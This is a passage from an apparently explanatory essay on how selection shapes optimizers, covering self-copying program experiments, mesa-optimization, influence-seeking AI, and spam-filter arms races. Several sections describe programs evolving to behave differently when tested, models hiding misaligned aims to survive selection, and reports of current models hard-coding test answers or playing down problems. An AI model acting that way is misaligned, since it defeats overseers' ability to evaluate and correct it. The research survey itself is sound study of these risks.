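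The 2024 paper attributed the rise of self-copying programs mainly to the strings modifying themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of that paper's authors, corrected this in *BFF*. In the original experiment, the researchers noticed a self-copying program only after it had taken over. The 2026 team built a detector that finds the first one directly, then compared the original system with generating strings at random.

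| How the strings arise | Average number tested before the first self-copying program |
|---|---|
| Pairs run together, as in the 2024 experiment | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra value that helps to align copies | 94,000 |

The comparison slightly favours random generation, because people who knew the language chose the two best mixtures of bytes. Even so, interaction between programs is clearly not an especially good way to find the first self-copying program. But a program needs interaction to take over a population, because it has to overwrite its neighbours. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the interactions that assemble long copied strings from shorter ones. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over.

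In BFF, then, random search is enough to produce the first self-copying program, and selection among self-copying programs can begin only afterwards.

### Copying and problem-solving together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random programs and gave them tasks like Avida's. They filled 32 separate grids with 524,288 random programs for the Z80 processor, each 32 bytes long, and gave each grid its own formula, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. Before a program could interact with a neighbour, the system tested it on three input numbers. A wrong answer gave it a 30% chance of interacting. Three right answers raised the chance to as much as 100%, minus a penalty for the number of steps it used. As in BFF, an interaction meant running two programs as one, so a program spread only if its code overwrote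 its partner.

Solving the task therefore brought more opportunities to copy but did none of the copying. Over a million epochs, programs evolved that did both.

The first successful copiers moved two bytes at a time with a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes of the program. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell because they had no room for anything else. A more compact type later replaced them, using a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory and leaving most of the program free for arithmetic. The compact type also survived mutations better, so it took over even when the researchers removed the tasks, though more slowly. When they disabled the block-copy instruction and all its close relatives except one that copies a single byte, programs evolved a loop around that one. The loop took over consistently when there were tasks, but without them its takeover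 was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

Success on the harder formulas depended on contact between the grids. Normally, 5% of a program's interactions were with a program from anywhere in the population. When the researchers cut the grids off from one another, programs solved only formulas without powers of *n*. The researchers also devoted the entire population to one formula at a time, which gave each formula 32 times as many programs. Across all these runs, programs solved at most 15 of the 32 formulas, all among the simplest.

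Partial credit made no significant difference either. In one version of the Z80 experiment, a program's chance of interacting rose as its answers got closer to the correct number. This result is compatible with Avida's because the two experiments rewarded different things. Avida rewarded working functions whose parts were useful again later, whereas a number close to *n*³ can come from code that has nothing in common with code for computing *n*³. For partial credit to help, near misses have to contain parts that a better variant can reuse. In the Z80 experiment, those parts came from programs that had solved other problems.

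Programs solved formulas less often when they also had to copy themselves. Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system copied programs perfectly, so each program could use all 32 bytes for its task. Programs then solved the formulas with *n*² in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60% when they had to copy themselves. For formulas with *n*³, the rates were 21 to 31% with system copying and 4 to 7% with self-copying. People and ordinary file systems likewise copy most AI prompts and models, so these variants don't have to use any of their own capacity for copying.

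The experiment also produced a second, better-measured case of programs that behaved differently under test. The system gave each program its input number through a storage slot in the processor, which held a number from 0 to 15 during a test and always held 0 during an interaction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check the slot and stop early when it was not 0. Some skipped copying themselves during the test, which was an advantage because the system discarded that copy and the extra steps lowered their chance of interacting. Across 800 runs, stopping early only during tests was more common when the penalty for extra steps was larger, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

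These programs had nothing to hide and only saved time, whereas Ofria's programs survived because they hid their speed. Programs can evolve to distinguish a test from normal operation whenever behaving differently in the two situations gives them an advantage and a signal indicates which one they are in.

### When a language model writes the mutations

Random mutation breaks most programs, but a language model can read a program and propose a sensible edit. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running.

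This was a breeder setting, because people chose the measure of success (survival time, with a bonus for outlasting opponents) and told the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to improve the programs. The experiment therefore can't show what undesigned selection would do, but it does show how the choice of opponents affects what evolves.

In the first experiment, the researchers evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people, with 1,000 rounds of editing and selection each time. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But the average evolved program won or drew against only 27.9% of the human programs, because most had specialized against the one opponent they had faced.

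In each round of the second experiment, the model evolved a program to beat a growing list of opponents, the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers then measured *generality*, the share of 317 human-written programs that a new program could defeat or draw with, having never faced them. Across 96 independent runs, average generality rose over the rounds, even when each program had to beat only the previous winner. One of the best programs defeated or drew with about 85% of the human-written ones.

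Making programs compete against more opponents also reduced cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Runs in which programs had to beat up to ten earlier winners had 77% fewer cycles than runs in which they had to beat only the previous winner. An attacker who adapts only to the latest filter may likewise lose the ability to beat an older one.

The model had little of this skill beforehand. On its first attempt, without any selection, it wrote programs that beat an average of 1.7% of the human ones. With eight attempts, counting an opponent as beaten if any of the eight won, the figure rose to 22.1%. Kumar and colleagues compare these results with those of the evolved programs, which as a group beat 89.1%. The comparison favors evolution because the evolved group came from hundreds of thousands of attempts, so it does not show how much of the gain came from accumulating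 improvements and how much from trying more often.

### How far these results reach

All of these worlds are tiny. The Z80 programs were 32 bytes long, and the programs that first performed EQU had between 49 and 356 instructions. The Avida experiment rewarded only nine operations, so it could not have shown how far selection would go with a longer list.

The instruction sets were often unusually forgiving. Ray considered ordinary machine code "brittle", meaning that almost no possible programs work, and designed Tierra's language to avoid this. It had only 32 instructions, and programs found code by matching labels instead of by exact numerical address. The Z80 result weakens this objection, since engineers designed that instruction set for real computers, not for evolution. But the simulation was still forgiving, because any reference to memory outside the 64 bytes that two programs shared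 wrapped around to a location inside them. A faulty address therefore didn't crash the program. Ordinary software lacks this protection, which is a serious obstacle for malware that changes at random.

Using a language model to edit programs can avoid much of this fragility, because the edited programs usually still run. But much of the adaptation may then come from the model's training rather than from selection.

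Progress also tended to level off. In Tierra, programs under pressure to be small shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 and needed less than a fifth as many processor steps to copy themselves. Other runs with the same settings got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even when they ran for longer. The Core War programs kept changing, but more and more slowly, partly because of how the experiment was designed. Each new winner joined a growing list of opponents and made up a smaller share of it, so what counted as success changed less from round to round. Outside the laboratory, the makers of filters have no such reason to slow down, and attackers may have to keep adapting for as long as the filters change.

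## How one search can give rise to a second optimizer

Tierra had no rule that favoured parasites, yet selection for fast copying produced them. A *secondary optimizer* is an optimization process that arises inside another one and pushes toward something else. Most of the theory about when this happens comes from posts and papers that AI safety researchers wrote between 2019 and 2021, and it contains much more argument than experiment.

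### Selecting and steering

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process tries candidates, gets feedback on each one, and ends up with a good one. Simulated annealing, for example, is an algorithm that makes random changes to a solution and, over time, becomes less likely to keep changes that make it worse. Bad candidates do little harm because only the final result matters. A *control* process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile senses its target and corrects its course as it flies, but it can't go back and try another route.

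In Demski's account, a single filter is a weak selection process and natural selection is a much stronger one. Control also comes in degrees. A bottle cap doesn't sense or correct anything, while a thermostat corrects one temperature. A plant achieves complicated results in varied surroundings, although no part of it seems to store a target.

A system that steers can do so by selecting, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves to steer a single game to a win. A process that only selects can also create things that steer, as natural selection did when it produced plants.

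Many real cases fall in between. A spammer tries many messages, as in selection, but each message uses resources, and a failed campaign may lead the filter's makers to update it. Demski is "still somewhat confused" about where the boundary lies.

### Optimization without an optimizer

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization much as we did for spam, by whether a system still reaches a small set of target states after a disturbance. This definition covers both selection and control and requires no designer.

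One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. The program still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. A tree also qualifies, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Billiard balls don't qualify because nudging one changes where they all come to rest, and a bottle cap doesn't because nothing tends to bring back a water molecule that gets out of the bottle.

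The definition applies to the whole system, and Flint argues that we often can't single out a part that does the optimizing. Asking which part of a tree does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Senders and filters improve spam together, so we can't single out either one as the optimizer.

But a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies as an optimizing system. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks its path. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. Calling something an optimizing system therefore means little unless we also know which disturbances it can overcome. *Defining optimization*, a page on research into the foundations of agency, notes that no formal definition is currently accepted.

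### How a search could produce a rival

Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, describes how a secondary optimizer might start. The essay pictures a ball rolling down a bumpy hillside, as a stand-in for any search that improves by small steps. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The search sees only its immediate surroundings. A low bump can hide a steep drop that would take the ball much further down.
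2. Some features of the landscape influence where the search goes next. If two bumps push the ball in different directions, it follows one and leaves the other behind.
3. Features that keep the ball close to them go on influencing it, while the others drop out.
4. After many such encounters, the ball is mostly near features that are good at holding and steering it. Competition between these features has become a second optimization process, and it can keep the ball from descending.

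The "demons" of the title are a metaphor for the features that win, such as a winding path with high walls. Wentworth's argument is about the process that produces demons, and he takes no position on whether they have to be intelligent.

The essay's best example is metabolism. Chemical systems tend toward states with lower free energy, which is roughly the energy available to do work. They get there by small random changes, so a substance can stay in a high-energy state for a long time if every way out requires a burst of energy first. Sugar on a shelf, for instance, doesn't burn, even though burning would release a lot of energy. Enzymes in living cells lower some of these energy barriers and so determine which reactions happen.

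In Wentworth's account, some early chemicals happened to raise or lower barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves. More copies had more influence over the barriers, which led to still more copies. Natural selection among these chemicals was the secondary optimizer, and cells are among its products. Selection favours cells that store free energy for later use, while the original process lowers free energy. Cells' reactions still lower free energy overall, but cells change how and when this happens.

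Enzymes do steer chemistry, so the outcome of this story is certain. It is much less clear how the first self-copying chemicals arose. Metabolism therefore shows that one search can give rise to another, but not how likely this is.

Another example is a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour by causing a father to have only sons. It can spread if it sits on the Y chromosome, which passes only from father to son, even though daughters become more valuable to their parents as females become rarer. Suppose every male has ten offspring. An ordinary Y chromosome passes to five sons and one with the gene passes to ten, so the ratio of males with the gene to males without it doubles each generation. If the gene starts in one male in 1,000, it would reach half of all males in ten generations, and the population could eventually die out for lack of females.

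Critics of the essay asked how a demon differs from an ordinary dead end, since searches often get stuck in the first pit they reach without any competition. Wentworth replied that a secondary optimizer exists only if a process is selecting among rival patterns. The landscape also needs some regularity, so that a bump that steers the ball now will tend to steer it later. If the landscape is pure noise, success in one round doesn't predict success in the next. The need for regularity is much like natural selection's requirement that heritability be above zero. Wentworth could not say which measurable properties of a landscape would be enough.

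Another commenter pointed out that a search on a computer can restart from a saved copy, whereas a physical process can lose resources to whatever exploits it. A developer who finds that training has gone wrong can reload last week's model.

### The Tessellating Hills model

Shortly after Wentworth's essay, *Tessellating Hills* (DaemonicSigil, 2020) tried to produce a demon in a simple mathematical landscape. The search tries to make this function as low as possible:

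*L*(*x*) = −*x*₀ + ε Σⱼ *x*ⱼ · splotchⱼ(*x*), with *j* running from 1 to 16

- *x*₀ to *x*₁₆ are the 17 coordinates of the search's current position.
- Each *splotch* is a fixed pattern of hills and valleys, made by adding a few random sine waves.
- ε (epsilon) is a small number that makes the hills low near the starting point.

The first term is a constant slope, so the search can gain by increasing *x*₀ unless a hill gets in the way. Each pattern has its own coordinate, which sets its strength. For example, moving ten times as far from zero along *x*₃ makes the third pattern's hills ten times as high. If those hills tend to push the search further along *x*₃, the pattern strengthens itself. Once ε*x*₃ is around 1, the pattern's slopes can be about as steep as the constant slope and cancel it.

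The search used gradient descent, starting with every coordinate at zero and moving downhill in steps of constant size with random noise added. For about 2,500 steps, *x*₀ increased steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to amplify itself. By about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley these patterns had created, and *x*₀ stopped increasing. The published graphs show a single run.

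One reader said the model was "rigged a bit", because the function gives every pattern a direction that makes it stronger. The model's creator agreed that it was "pretty contrived" and said it did not show how common demons are in real life. That seems right, since in a real search someone would have to check whether moving in a given direction strengthens the pattern that pushes that way.

It is also unclear whether the model contains any selection. Another reader reran it with one pattern instead of 16, and the search still got stuck. A lone pattern has no rivals, so competition between patterns can't have been the cause. The creator replied that with some random settings the search did not get stuck. The reader answered that the hills in the creator's example lay at an unusual angle, and that even this run slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. The search may just catch on the first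 suitable ridge. A rerun with 1,000 patterns seemed to be heading for a similar halt after 10,000 steps, but the person who ran it had not adjusted the settings for the larger size.

So the model shows that a self-strengthening pattern can trap a search, which covers the second and third steps of Wentworth's argument but not the fourth, competition. One could test for competition by running the model thousands of times and checking whether the patterns that strengthen themselves fastest win more often than slower ones.

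### A search inside a single model

A training process can also produce a model that does its own searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case. It defines an optimizer more narrowly than Flint does, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A tree does not meet this definition. The paper calls the training process the *base optimizer* and a trained model that contains such a search a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is from the Greek for "below").

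The model's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would earn the same reward, so training wouldn't favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would competently find the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues also point to evolution, which produced human brains that can plan and often pursue aims other than having as many descendants as possible. They offer this only as an "evocative analogy".

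"Risks from Learned Optimization" avoids the older term "optimization daemons" because it makes the process sound human. The paper stresses that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a search, not a small agent inside it. Earlier experiments had shown that neural networks can learn optimization algorithms. In 2019 it was still conjecture that ordinary training would produce powerful searches with the wrong objective, and the paper describes the conditions for this as very poorly understood.

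Selection in a population of spam messages or agents works differently, because no member has to search for anything.

| | Learned inner optimizer | Secondary optimizer in a population |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search happens | Inside one trained model | Across many variants and rounds of copying |
| What one member does | Compares plans or outputs | May only follow fixed instructions, like Tierra's parasites |
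| Where the objective is | In the model's internals | Nowhere in particular; the surroundings determine what spreads |
| What happens if someone deletes one member | That search ends | Usually little, because other variants continue |
| Where to look for evidence | The model's internal workings | Records of which variants left copies |

A secondary optimizer and inner optimizers can also occur together. In the metabolism example, Wentworth regards natural selection as the secondary optimizer and cells as inner optimizers that it produced. Selection among AI agents could likewise favour agents that plan, if planning helps them get copied.

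### An outer loop that brings out hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how selection among learning programs changes what the programs do. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. The incentive to make users easier to predict is "hidden" if the program doesn't act on it.

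In one experiment, each program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point and raised the next round's by a full point. A program that always cooperated would average 0 points per round, and one that always defected would average −0.5. Each program learned only from its current reward, so it should have learned to defect, and the programs did so when trained on their own.

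The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trained many programs side by side. At regular intervals, it ranked the programs by their reward in the interval's last round, replaced the worst 20% with copies of programs from the best 20%, and randomly changed settings such as how fast the programs learn. With this loop and a large population, programs often learned to cooperate.

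A program that cooperated in the last round had probably cooperated in the round before, so it was collecting the extra point. It therefore tended to rank above the habitual defectors, and the loop copied it, even though no program had started to plan ahead. More frequent copying made this more common, as did larger populations, which were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative program.

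The other experiment was a prediction task. Each program had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Guessing slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but reduces the error later. Programs trained alone kept guessing zero. Those under the outer loop often guessed above 0.5, which changed the task.

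This is better evidence than the Tessellating Hills run, because Krueger and colleagues compared the same kind of learner with and without selection. But far-sighted behaviour in a short-sighted learner doesn't prove that selection produced it. They also tried a different learning method with no outer loop, and in three of five runs it went on cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it credited its current cooperation with rewards that its previous cooperation had earned.

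The team also built a simulated news service with 20 recommenders under the outer loop. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the loop, accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests also changed faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, the loop changed users less when accuracy was below 60% and more when it was above 60%. The team had designed the simulated users' interests to change in response to articles, so the result shows that selection can increase such change but not how large the effect would be on a real news site.

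They tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that a program's cooperation benefited one of its rivals. This mostly worked in the two simple tests, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time in a population of ten with copying after every round. It did not work well in the news simulation.

In all these experiments, people set up the outer loop on purpose and chose how to rank the programs. The results show that selection can bring out behaviour its designers did not intend, but not that a selection loop will form by itself.

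### Processes that survive a change of participants

Markets may contain loops that nobody installed. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates this with several versions of a fictional story. Companies adopt AI managers to keep up with their rivals, and the most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for people to follow. In every version, this economy eventually uses up resources that humans need to survive. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves and keep up instead of being bypassed.

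Critch attributes this to a control loop in which any company that automates less falls behind. This would be steering in Demski's sense, although nobody directs it. Critch prefers not to call such a process an agent and notes that some are beneficial, such as a market in which private regulators compete to find better safety rules. If this account is right, making one company's AI safer would not be enough, because other companies would continue as before. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

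The stories are illustrations rather than evidence. One reader objected that they assume companies will always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist.

In the discussion of the post, the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection. They argued that the story works only if the AI systems fail the people they are supposed to serve. An AI manager aligned with its shareholders would tell the board where things were heading and keep enough resources for people to live on. Christiano also doubted that keeping those resources would be much of a competitive disadvantage. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income, while one saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Assuming simple compound growth, that investor would still have about two thirds of its original share by the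 time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Another commenter added that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers told them the truth about the danger.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Each board lets its AI manager consult it less often to keep up with rivals, but wishes all the other boards would stop. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. This part of the dispute is largely about what to call such a system. The underlying factual question is how much a company gains by neglecting human interests, and neither side had measurements.

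The objection does expose a weakness in the phrase "agent-agnostic". A process can continue when any one participant is replaced but stop if most of them change. In Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant, a distracted walker will catch up with the others, but the group will turn around if everyone learns that the restaurant is closed. How robust such a process is depends on how many participants would have to change to stop it, and how much each would lose by changing alone.

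### Patterns that seek influence

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had earlier described another way selection could work against its designers. Some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, try to expand their own influence, and they tend to become more common unless something suppresses them. Training might produce AI systems like this because developers deploy systems that score well, which would give a system that wanted influence a reason to score well. Its score would look the same as that of a system that did what its developers wanted.

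In the essay, Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would find such systems. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seeking might be common. On the other hand, training changes a model gradually, so the model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Christiano still considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

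Unlike the bumps on Wentworth's hillside, these systems would need to understand how developers judge them, and that understanding could make them hard to remove. If developers favour systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. Suppression works only while the people or programs doing it know more than the systems they are checking. Christiano applies the argument to a single computer and to an economy of interacting systems.

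*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, develops this selection argument, warning that removing models with visible bad motives may leave models whose motives are harder to see. Suppose training produces 80 visibly misaligned models, 18 good ones and 2 that hide their aims. A test that removes all the visibly misaligned models raises the hidden share from 2% to 10%. If training had instead produced 8 visibly misaligned models, 90 good ones and 2 hidden ones, the same test would raise the hidden share only to about 2.2%.

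In both cases the test leaves the ratio of hidden to good models unchanged, so testing alone creates no new hidden models. The danger is greater if developers keep training against the test. In one proposed test, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment, to see whether it gives itself the maximum. If they punish the model for doing so, it might learn only to disbelieve such offers.

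Redwood Research says it is far from certain that models with such motives will arise. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write the expected test answers directly into their code, train on the test set or play down problems to score well, but describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent". Models that survive selection by pursuing influence remain a conjecture.

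## Spam and the filters that shape it

Email spam is probably the best-documented case of filters and senders adapting to each other. Public archives hold messages from 1998 onward, and old versions of at least one popular filter still run. Researchers can therefore check which techniques spread, which disappeared and what the filters could detect at the time.

### One turn of the cycle

*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes the contest between spammers and filters from the filter makers' side, mainly at Microsoft's email service Hotmail. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" were reliable signs of spam. As filters became common, senders learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add. By 2007, Hotmail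 was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail, and Microsoft's researchers could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

One turn of the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The filter's makers train it on recently labelled mail.
2. Senders open accounts with the email service and send themselves test messages until some arrive.
3. They send the successful version in bulk. Some keep watching their test accounts and change the message when it stops arriving.
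4. Some recipients click, reply or buy, so senders learn which campaigns made money.
5. Senders reuse the templates and mailing software that worked, and others copy them.
6. Volunteers label the new spam, and the makers retrain the filter.

This can happen quickly. Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well on a broad range of old mail, but spammers had adapted within a week of their introduction. Such speed is typical of directed change, and the test accounts gave senders the feedback they needed. (A filter that hid or delayed its decisions would provide less feedback.)

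Hotmail's figures also show selection among spam techniques. In 2003, 5% of the spam it received disguised letters with an unusual encoding. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible markup rose from 7% to 15%. Senders could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect. The filters had made spam more varied, although their makers needed it to be more uniform.

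### What senders copy and what they change

Senders and their software copy spam messages, whereas a self-spreading program copies itself. Besides wording, senders reuse offers, address lists, mailing programs and ways to access other people's computers. By 2007, specialists were infecting home computers and renting them out to spammers, in at least one case for $3 per computer per month.

Because many filters block close matches to known spam, senders randomize the text while keeping the offer and the general technique. Techniques therefore last longer than individual messages, so they are a better place to look for accumulated gains.

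New techniques appeared fairly slowly. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *SPUTR*, reported 55 tricks he had collected from the bodies of spam and phishing messages since January 2003. (Phishing messages impersonate someone the recipient trusts, usually to steal passwords or money.) This comes to about three tricks every two months, and the rate of invention was probably lower, since some tricks must have been in use before he started collecting. Senders could produce endless variants of a message from a limited set of techniques.

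Filters, recipients and senders all help select which spam techniques stay in use. Senders optimize deliberately, but they cannot control which techniques filters will make unprofitable next.

### A sender who pays for changes

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest between spammers and filters as a game. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word in a message by how much more often it appears in spam than in good mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

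The sender earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through, but each change to a message has a cost, which stands for things like a weaker sales pitch. The sender's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that would get the message past the filter, and to make them only if they cost less than a delivery is worth.

In the simplest version, a delivery is worth 20 and adding a word costs 1. Suppose each added word lowers the total score by 0.5. A message 4 points above the threshold needs 8 extra words, which leaves the sender a profit of 12. A message 15 points above needs 30, so the sender is better off giving up.

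Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Before the sender made any changes, the filter missed 94 spam messages. When the sender could add words, it missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that accounted for the sender's strategy by estimating how likely it was that a spammer had disguised another message to produce each incoming one. This filter missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

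Disguises were harder to undo when the sender replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spam messages and the improved one missed 164.

The results depend on each side knowing a lot about the other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, and study how an attacker could learn enough by probing it. The improved filter has a similar advantage, because its design relies on knowing how much each change hurts the sender and on assuming that the sender always makes the best changes.

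Dalvi and colleagues also let the filter and the senders respond to each other repeatedly. When senders could add words, the two sides never reached a balance, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Words that senders added to look harmless became common in spam, so the next filter no longer treated them as harmless, and senders switched to other words. The first set then became rare in spam again, which made it useful to senders again.

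### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes when this kind of retraining settles. A prediction is "performative" if it changes what it predicts, as a spam filter's predictions do when senders respond to them. Retraining has reached a *stable point* when the filter's makers train on the spam their current filter provokes and get the same filter back.

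Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

- ε (epsilon) is the *sensitivity* of the data: the most that the mix of messages can shift, per unit of change in the filter's settings.
- β (beta) is the *smoothness* of the loss, which is the measure of the filter's errors that training tries to reduce. It limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change slightly. A large β means that a small shift in the data can push the settings hard.
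- γ (gamma) is the *strong convexity* of the loss: the least it can curve upward around the best settings. A large γ means that the data pin those settings down firmly.

Retraining therefore settles at a stable point if senders don't react too strongly to each change in the filter and the filter doesn't overreact to their reactions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round.

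This small example is adapted from a simulation in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026). The filter's only setting, θ (theta), is its estimate of how many harmless words senders add to the average spam message. The loss is half the squared error, for which β and γ both equal 1, so the condition is ε < 1. The best estimate is always the average number of harmless words added in the latest spam. Senders see the current estimate and change how many words they add.

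| Words that senders add, on average | ε | Successive estimates, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, and so on toward 20 |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, and so on without limit |
| 10 − θ | 1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, and so on forever |

In the last row, senders add one fewer word each time the estimate rises by one word. The condition narrowly fails, and the estimate alternates between two values, much as the filter's performance did in Dalvi's repeated game.

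A stable filter is the best one for the spam it provokes, but it may not work well, because a different filter might provoke spam that is easier to catch.

Real filters also break some of the assumptions. A message either passes or doesn't, so a slight change to the filter can make a sender abandon a template all at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data respond in jumps like this. The overall response may be smoother when thousands of senders switch at different points. Neural networks are another difficulty because their loss usually has many separate low points. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar convergence result for them, but only under stronger assumptions about how the data respond.

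Neither model lets gains build up, which is a bigger limitation for our question. In the basic version of performative prediction, the spam depends only on the current filter, so bringing back an old filter would bring back the old spam. In Dalvi's repeated game, the sender starts every round from the original messages. The models explain how spam can keep changing, but we need the historical record to tell whether it accumulates improvements.

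### Which techniques died out

Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied that record in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They used SpamArchive, a public collection, and covered 2003 to 2006 at an average of 38,889 messages a month. To count techniques, they relied on SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that runs hundreds of small tests on each message. One test might look for a subject line in capitals and another for an impossible date. Pu and Webb tracked how often each of 495 tests found a match over time, and sorted the results into three groups:

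- *Extinction*: the technique declined to zero or nearly zero.
- *Co-existence*: it stayed in use through the end of the study, although the filter could detect it.
- *Complex*: it fluctuated a lot or combined different trends.

Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and a newer version of SpamAssassin.

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
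|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

The close match on extinction is less impressive than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which also counts a technique as extinct if it hardly ever appeared.

Pu and Webb argued that successful filters caused the extinctions. One of their examples is HTML obfuscation, which uses a message's formatting code to hide its words from filters. It became common in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year, a decline they attributed to filters learning to detect it. But illegal characters in subject lines remained common despite detection, so they considered this technique a success for spammers.

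Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, checked these explanations by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million messages from 1998 to 2010. They found that SpamAssassin first tested for HTML obfuscation in 2004, which they say fits Pu and Webb's account. But the decline began before that release, so if filtering caused it, other filters must have started it. Illegal characters in subject lines appeared in about 1% of spam before SpamAssassin could detect them and in about 5% afterwards.

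Each version of SpamAssassin worked best on spam from just before its release. The January 2007 version was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of messages to 1% after SpamAssassin began testing for them.

Hotmail's experience supports the conclusion that spammers dropped techniques once filters caught them, but the before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates the effect. People write a test when a technique is common, and a technique at its peak will tend to decline whatever the filter does. The rule writers also seem to have concentrated on types of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, so a technique was more likely to survive if it stayed rare.

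A spammer may have reason to keep using a technique that filters can detect. SpamAssassin blocks a message only if its combined score is high enough, so a single detected feature may not get it blocked. Dropping the technique can also be expensive. Signs that a message came from a home internet connection became more common after SpamAssassin started looking for them, probably because hijacked home computers were such a cheap way to send mail.

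Some spammers also kept using old techniques. In 2010, the newest version of SpamAssassin was the best match for only 60% of spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders used outdated mailing software or still believed in their old methods. Spam that best matched the 2007 version was becoming more common again that year. The newest version detected it less well, and the researchers suspect that spammers had noticed. This looks like the circular pattern in Dalvi's game, where a technique becomes useful again after filters stop looking for it.

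### Machine-written spam

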